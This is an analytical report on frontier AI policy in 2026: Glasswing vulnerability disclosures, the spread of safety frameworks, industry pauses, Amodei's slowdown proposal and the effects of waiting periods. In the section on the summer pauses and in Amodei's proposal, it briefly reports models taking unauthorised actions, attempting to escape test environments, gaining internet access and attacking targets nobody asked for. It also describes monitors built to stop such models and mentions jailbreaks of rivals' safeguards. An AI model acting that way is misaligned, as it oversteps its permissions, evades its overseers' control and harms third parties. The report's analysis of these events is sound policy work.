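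Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 22 May that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, and that several were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model.

Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects for security flaws. One flaw it found was in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use. An attacker could have used it to forge a bank website's certificate and make a fake site look genuine. The library's maintainers fixed the flaw.

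As far as Anthropic knows, most of the open-source flaws it reported remain unfixed. The May figures in the table come from the first version of the company's dashboard, which Coopersmith (2026) quoted in a security mailing list post, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and from the company's update of the same day. The later figures come from the current dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) and include flaws found by other Claude models.

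| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws fixed | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been fixed doubled between the two dates, but the backlog of unfixed flaws tripled because Anthropic reported about 21 a day and maintainers fixed about three. At three fixes a day, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if no new reports came in. That estimate is too pessimistic if many of the reports are wrong, and nobody had independently checked 3,225 of the 5,087 before maintainers received them.

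People were the bottleneck in fixing flaws. Someone has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, and write and test a repair, and many of the people who do this for open-source software are volunteers. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. The company said serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, but that figure presumably leaves out flaws that haven't been fixed yet, including the slowest. Even two weeks would have used up most of the 16 days before GPT-5.5's release.

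VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives an even lower count of 217 fixes. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), the counts differ because VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counted only entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, whereas the dashboard's 629 also includes repairs by maintainers who never replied to the report. VulnCheck's count had risen by only 15 since early September. It is unclear how many of the 629 fixes were in place by 28 August, when GLM-5.3's weights came out, though that number matters most for judging the head start.

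Anthropic's public record also omits most of Glasswing, because it doesn't include flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own software. Companies can usually repair their own code faster than volunteers can respond to outsiders' reports. However, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy, so those repairs did not depend on withholding a model.

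Even a finished patch protects only the people who install it. Attackers can also use a published patch to find the flaw it fixes, as in Lee's test on Firefox.

Some defenders also started late. Power, water and health organisations were poorly represented among the first 50 partners, and those that joined in June had at most 87 days before GLM-5.3 appeared. Anthropic may not have chosen all of that delay, since Lawfare reported in May that the White House opposed giving another 70 companies access. Schneier on Security argues that 50 companies, however well chosen, could not replace the expertise of the whole research community, and that software for medical devices or regional banks was the most likely to be left out.

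Anthropic has since widened access. In October it merged Glasswing with another programme for security professionals into three levels of access, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that the company plans a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws from January 2027. Its May policy followed the industry's usual 90 days. A shorter period makes sense if attackers can now find the same flaws themselves, but it puts more pressure on maintainers who are already behind.

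### October 2026

In October, companies disclosed so many critical flaws that people began to call the month "Black October". Lambert mentions one flaw known as PHP2Shell and another in the software-development platform GitLab, and reports that emergency response teams were under strain. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance had a major security incident at the end of the month. In late November, Matthews (2026) wrote in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* about recent outages and cyberattacks in the United States and elsewhere.

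The timing has several possible explanations. GLM-5.3 had been available for about eight weeks, long enough for attackers and defenders to learn to use it. Under the 90-day convention, flaws that researchers reported in July would have become public in October, whether or not any attacker knew about them. Companies were also spending much more on looking for flaws. According to Epoch AI, serious flaws at 21 large technology organisations were already 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, though it warns that extra spending may explain much of the rise.

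Attackers also don't exploit every disclosed flaw. VulnCheck traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic by early November and found that attackers had exploited two of them. One was in Ghost, a publishing platform, and let strangers read a site's database without logging in. VulnCheck takes the low number as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but it could also be low because defenders repaired the flaws before attackers could use them.

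### Whether an open Mythos would have been "fine"

Early in October, before most of these disclosures, Lambert claimed that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked. He based this on the apparent calm since GLM-5.3's release. He thought a leak would have led to more break-ins, but by accelerating an existing problem rather than suddenly increasing the risk. In his view, people who predicted severe harm from open models had made a testable claim that was on course to be proved wrong.

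Lambert had been less confident in the spring. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* called the case of an open-weight Mythos more nuanced than earlier scares, because weaknesses in the world's software were a more tangible problem than the hypothetical biological risks of GPT-4.

On 30 October he withdrew part of his argument, saying he should have defined "fine" and given more credit to people who had soberly predicted a period of instability. He now expected a costly and difficult change in how the industry works with software. He still thought some warnings had gone too far, such as the podcaster Rob Wiblin's statement that the model would be "an actual disaster" in criminal hands.

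The main reply to Lambert is that a calm September doesn't show that April would have been calm, because defenders had time to prepare in between. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic say that Glasswing gave defenders a head start before malicious actors had similar models. When GLM-5.3 came out, partners had been searching their code for almost five months, and Firefox and wolfSSL no longer had some of the flaws that an attacker could have used in April.

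Lambert's side can reasonably reply that maintainers had fixed only a small part of what Anthropic reported in open-source software, so preparation can hardly explain why attackers did not exploit the rest. GPT-5.5's release in April also partly tested what happens when the world is unprepared, and no catastrophe followed. However, the partners' own products, such as operating systems, browsers and cloud services, are probably the most valuable targets, and outsiders cannot count the repairs to them. The GPT-5.5 test was limited because the model had safeguards and its developer could cut off attackers.

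The record does little to show which view is right, because both predict nearly the same thing. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that preparation prevented serious harm and that there would have been little harm anyway. If they put the chance of seeing little harm in the first month after GLM-5.3's release at 80% under the first view and 90% under the second, then seeing little harm should lower their confidence in the first view only from 50% to 47%.

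The events of October are also consistent with both views. Someone who credits preparation can say the disclosures show how much danger remained and how useful every extra month had been. Lambert can say that responders coped, and that the system is supposed to work this way, with a wave of discoveries leading to fixes. Choosing between these views would require knowing which flaws attackers had found independently, which of those Glasswing had already removed, and which attacks relied on AI. But attackers rarely reveal their tools, and Anthropic has said it will publish much more about its partners' findings only once users have widely installed the fixes.

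Even with that information, it would be hard to say how much of the benefit came from withholding the model. Glasswing combined a restriction on public access, early access for defenders, and $100 million in free use. Anthropic could have given defenders the same access and free use while selling the model to everyone, and defenders would still have found many of the same flaws. The restriction itself helped only with flaws that defenders repaired before a substitute appeared and that attackers would otherwise have exploited in the meantime, and nobody has counted those flaws.

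## Whether rivals follow one developer's restraint

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public 16 days later. Rivals have, however, adopted other precautions that Anthropic took first, mostly less burdensome ones. It is often hard to tell whether they were copying, because the leading developers reach similar capabilities at about the same time, have similar accidents and deal with the same governments. Any of these could lead two companies to take the same precaution a few weeks apart without either influencing the other.

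### How safety frameworks spread

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a trial version of its Preparedness Framework |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul |
| February 2025 | The deadline set in Seoul; Meta, Microsoft and Amazon publish frameworks |
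| November 2025 | At least 12 companies have published or announced one |

The companies that signed in Seoul promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon signed, and all three published that month, 17 months after Anthropic. If they had mainly been competing with Anthropic for staff and customers, their frameworks would probably have appeared at scattered dates. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025, which also suggests that the deadline mattered.

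OpenAI and Google DeepMind are better evidence of imitation because they published their policies before the Seoul summit. But they had influences other than Anthropic's example. The evaluation group now called METR was urging developers to adopt policies of this kind, and in autumn 2023 the British government asked leading companies to explain how they would manage the risks of more capable models.

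Imitation and government pressure can also work together. In the Seoul commitments, governments asked companies to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to promise not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds. Anthropic had already promised something very similar, which made it harder for other companies to call the request unworkable. Its example may therefore have influenced Meta through the governments. How much credit Anthropic deserves depends on whether officials would have found the idea elsewhere, and METR's campaign suggests that they might have.

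A company gives up far less by publishing a framework than by holding back a model, so companies that copied the framework did not necessarily show the same restraint. Several of them added the competitor clauses described earlier. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, also signed in Seoul, and two years later it published the weights of models whose safeguards testers easily got past.

Newer frameworks are even weaker evidence of imitation, because California has required large developers to publish them since January 2026. Anthropic now has one framework to comply with that law and a separate voluntary policy for what it considers best practice.

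### Three biological designations in ten weeks

Anthropic's ASL-3 decision is a more direct test, because it was a precautionary designation and two rivals made similar ones soon afterwards.

| Developer | Model | Date in 2025 | Days after Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 22 May | 0 |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | 17 July | 56 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August | 71 |

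OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that its model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied the safeguards for its High level anyway. Google DeepMind's model reached an early warning level that the company had set below its threshold for CBRN weapons. All three companies added security measures, controls on use and real-time monitoring. Bengio and colleagues report that the companies did so because their tests could not rule out that the models might help people make biological weapons.

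OpenAI would probably have done this without Anthropic. In February 2025 it warned that its models were close to being able to help novices make known biological threats. In April it rewrote its framework to require safeguards before releasing any High model. That month, five weeks before Claude Opus 4, it also released o3 with a monitor for dangerous questions about biological and chemical weapons. Such safeguards take months to build and test, so eight weeks was hardly enough time to start from nothing after Anthropic's announcement.

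There is less public evidence about Google DeepMind's plans. Its framework had included early warning tests since May 2024, and Deep Think was then among the most capable models, so the company's own rules could also explain its actions.

Anthropic's example may have made OpenAI's decision easier. Each company had to decide how to respond to an ambiguous result, and it is easier to restrict a model without proof of danger after a competitor has done so and kept its customers. But if there was already a 90% chance that OpenAI would designate its model that summer, Anthropic's decision could have raised that chance by at most 10 percentage points.

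Whatever caused them, the three designations are evidence against the substitution argument's premise that rivals' models will have weaker safeguards. In biology, the closest rivals introduced comparable safeguards within ten weeks, leaving amateurs with fewer unprotected models to switch to.

### Developers that did not follow

Tests of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 showed that the strongest Chinese open-weight models still offered much less protection a year later. Z.ai waited two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3's weights, a small step towards restraint, but it gave up control of the model once it published them.

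American companies also varied in how well they followed. Google adopted stronger safeguards in 2025, but Far.ai's jailbreaks of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google sold in 2026, showed that skilled users could still get around the safeguards. Counting the companies that have a policy will overstate how far good practice has spread if some apply it badly.

Developers seem most likely to follow a rival's restraint when they already have similar rules, keep their weights private and can add the safeguard without withdrawing a product. These developers' models also pose the least danger as substitutes. Improvements at the second and third most careful companies do little to hinder an attacker who needs only one unprotected model.

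### The pauses of summer 2026

Pausing work on a model requires a larger sacrifice, and the leading companies rarely announced such pauses before 2026. Between July and November of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic announced several.

| Company | What it held back | When in 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | High-risk training environments and some hacking tests for unreleased models | Several weeks in summer | Unauthorised actions by its models |
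| OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks in August | The Hugging Face breach and Astra's hacking ability |
| OpenAI | The launch of Astra | Early September | To strengthen safeguards |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A research model gained limited access to the internet |
| Anthropic | Training of its next model | November to January | No incident; to improve security and alignment |

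OpenAI paused some work in August without following Anthropic's lead. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that on 14 August Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. OpenAI announced its pause four days later. Anthropic revealed only on 1 September that it had also paused some work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenAI's openness may have encouraged Anthropic to disclose its pause, but each company stopped because of its own incidents.

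OpenAI and Anthropic also responded to similar incidents in similar ways. As Nolan reports, OpenAI introduced monitoring that alerts its staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and stops the model automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks a model's attempts to escape its test environment and calls in a person. Both companies asked METR to review the incidents.

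Employees put pressure on several companies at once. After the incidents, more than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow the most advanced AI development if necessary. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and both their companies endorsed it within hours. Some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter.

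OpenAI also had reason to worry about losing staff, since several leaders of its safety work had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would leave if there was no pause. This supports Amodei's claim that companies respond to what employees want, but it does not show that employees wanted OpenAI to copy Anthropic, which was then publicly the less cautious of the two.

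Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. If a company pauses only after an accident, its rivals have little to imitate until they have an accident themselves.

### Amodei's September proposal

On 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to improve its models' capabilities more slowly. His first reason was that AI was advancing much faster because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. His second was the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

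He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. They check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
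3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and has since begun working with embedded evaluators. The other two steps need partners. Embedding evaluators does not slow a company down by itself, but it would let rivals believe one another if they later promised to slow down together.

The heads of three rival developers publicly agreed with Amodei within about a day. Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, quotes Sam Altman as calling the evaluators a great idea and promising that "we will do the same". Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, thought the details needed refining but the "direction is correct".

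Only Altman promised to do anything. If OpenAI gives evaluators the same access, that will be the clearest case so far of a rival matching a specific commitment that Anthropic made alone. Altman had also told employees that OpenAI was considering slowing its development, but *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the company had delayed Astra's launch the week before Amodei's essay appeared, so the essay can't have caused that delay. Nor did it cause the pause that began on 20 September, which followed another incident.

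President Trump rejected the idea as a gift to China and two days later called its premise a "sick conspiracy". Grech, writing on 17 September, complained that neither Altman nor Musk had defended the proposal since. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued for developing AI as fast as possible.

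The technology commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, found that Chinese AI leaders were not publishing anything similar to the essays their American counterparts had written about the dangers of their work. The American and Chinese governments did take one small step by agreeing on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

### What the White House accord adds

Trump persuaded six companies to sign a White House accord on 29 September. This could look like proof that the industry had followed Anthropic, and Amodei says the accord advocated steps similar to his first one.

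| Leader | Response to slowing down | Company signed the accord? |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, OpenAI | Agreed and promised embedded evaluators | Yes |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Agreed with the direction | Yes (Google) |
| Musk, xAI | Agreed | Yes |
| Huang, Nvidia | Opposed | Yes |

Since Huang signed too, a signature is poor evidence that a company accepted Amodei's argument. The accord also commits companies to less than he proposed. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the outside checker can be an auditor or an evaluator, so a company could probably rely on occasional audits without giving anyone ongoing access to its staff and training runs.

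The president's role makes imitation even harder to identify. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as Washington's response to a series of alarming safety failures, and Trump called it "morally binding". Companies had reasons to please him that were unrelated to Anthropic. Still, as in Seoul, a government took up a practice that some developers already supported and got others to promise a weaker version. A president may be able to persuade companies that would never follow a competitor, although this one wanted audits without a slowdown. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

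### Anthropic's November measures

On 30 November Anthropic took further steps on its own. As well as delaying its next model's training by at least six weeks, it paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei was willing to extend the training delay if necessary.

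These measures set a clearer example than the summer's pauses because no accident forced them. The waiting period is also easy to describe and copy. But Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90. Anthropic presumably chose the shorter wait because a longer one would put it at a greater disadvantage against rivals that have no waiting period.

Outsiders can't easily tell how far the training delay sets Anthropic back. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished training some models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. A third pointed out that OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems that autumn. OpenAI's two announced training pauses add up to about three and a half weeks, and it had also put its largest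 planned run on hold. If that is why Anthropic felt able to wait, then a rival's slowdown influenced Anthropic, the reverse of what Amodei usually describes.

Parekh cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, having fallen below their initial price the week before. Share prices move for many reasons, and one morning is not much evidence, but it is a counterexample for executives who fear that investors would never tolerate a delay.

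### How much time the measures buy

Besides the training delay, the AI Futures Project estimated the effect of waiting periods. Lifland gives the results as medians of wide ranges.

| Measure | What it postpones | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
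| 60 to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60 to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |

While training is delayed, Anthropic's staff can still improve existing models, develop better training methods and prepare the next run. On these figures, each day of delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only about an hour and a half. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

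A waiting period, by contrast, temporarily keeps the newest model out of the research that would produce the next one, so researchers have to use the previous model. Suppose that each new model makes research 30% faster than the one before. During a 14-day wait, the company does work that would take about 11 days with the new model, so it loses about three days. If it trains five such models in succession, it loses about 16 days. The delay grows with the number of models in the chain, so the 14-day wait postpones the later of the two milestones by more.

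The estimates for the 14-day wait assume that Anthropic keeps it in place for as long as AI is speeding up its own development, but so far Anthropic has promised only an experiment. The group assumed that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement, which it considered generous. Anthropic's wait covers only models that advance the frontier. A company would lose less time if it could avoid the wait by releasing many modest updates to its researchers.

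The figures also depend on how fast AI is already progressing. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI would probably become able to replace all of a company's human researchers in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They drew on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. If full automation were a year away, a two-week delay would add about 4% to the time remaining.

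One company's waiting period can postpone a capability for the world only if no other company reaches it first. Rivals are a few months apart at most, so a developer that uses its newest models immediately could overtake one that waits.

### What a small delay is worth as a precedent

Lifland thinks the 14-day wait is also useful as practice. A company that tries it will find out which research it has to stop, how staff might get around the rule, and how an evaluator could check compliance. Legislators would need to know the same things before imposing a wait on everyone.

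Such a law could matter much more than Anthropic's own delay. If Anthropic's example raised the chance of an industry-wide wait of 60 to 90 days by 10 percentage points, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about six days on average, at least twice the direct effect of the training delay. It would have to raise the chance by about 23 points to match the direct effect of the 14-day wait. Nobody knows whether the real figure is closer to 0 or to 23, and the direct estimates don't help because they exclude how other companies and governments respond.

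The example could also lead lawmakers to see 14 days as the responsible standard and settle for that instead of 60. An extra 10% chance of this mistake would take away between four and five days on average, most of the gain from the precedent.

Mowshowitz objects more broadly that Anthropic's example encourages rivals to match its speed as well as its safety practices, and that even its best practices are badly inadequate for superintelligence. If he is right, a rival that copies both could leave the world worse off. Amodei concedes that leaders speed up the field, and also says that a company can influence others without being in the lead. A developer that wants rivals to copy its caution therefore has some reason to accept second place, provided it stays close enough to keep competing with them for staff and customers.
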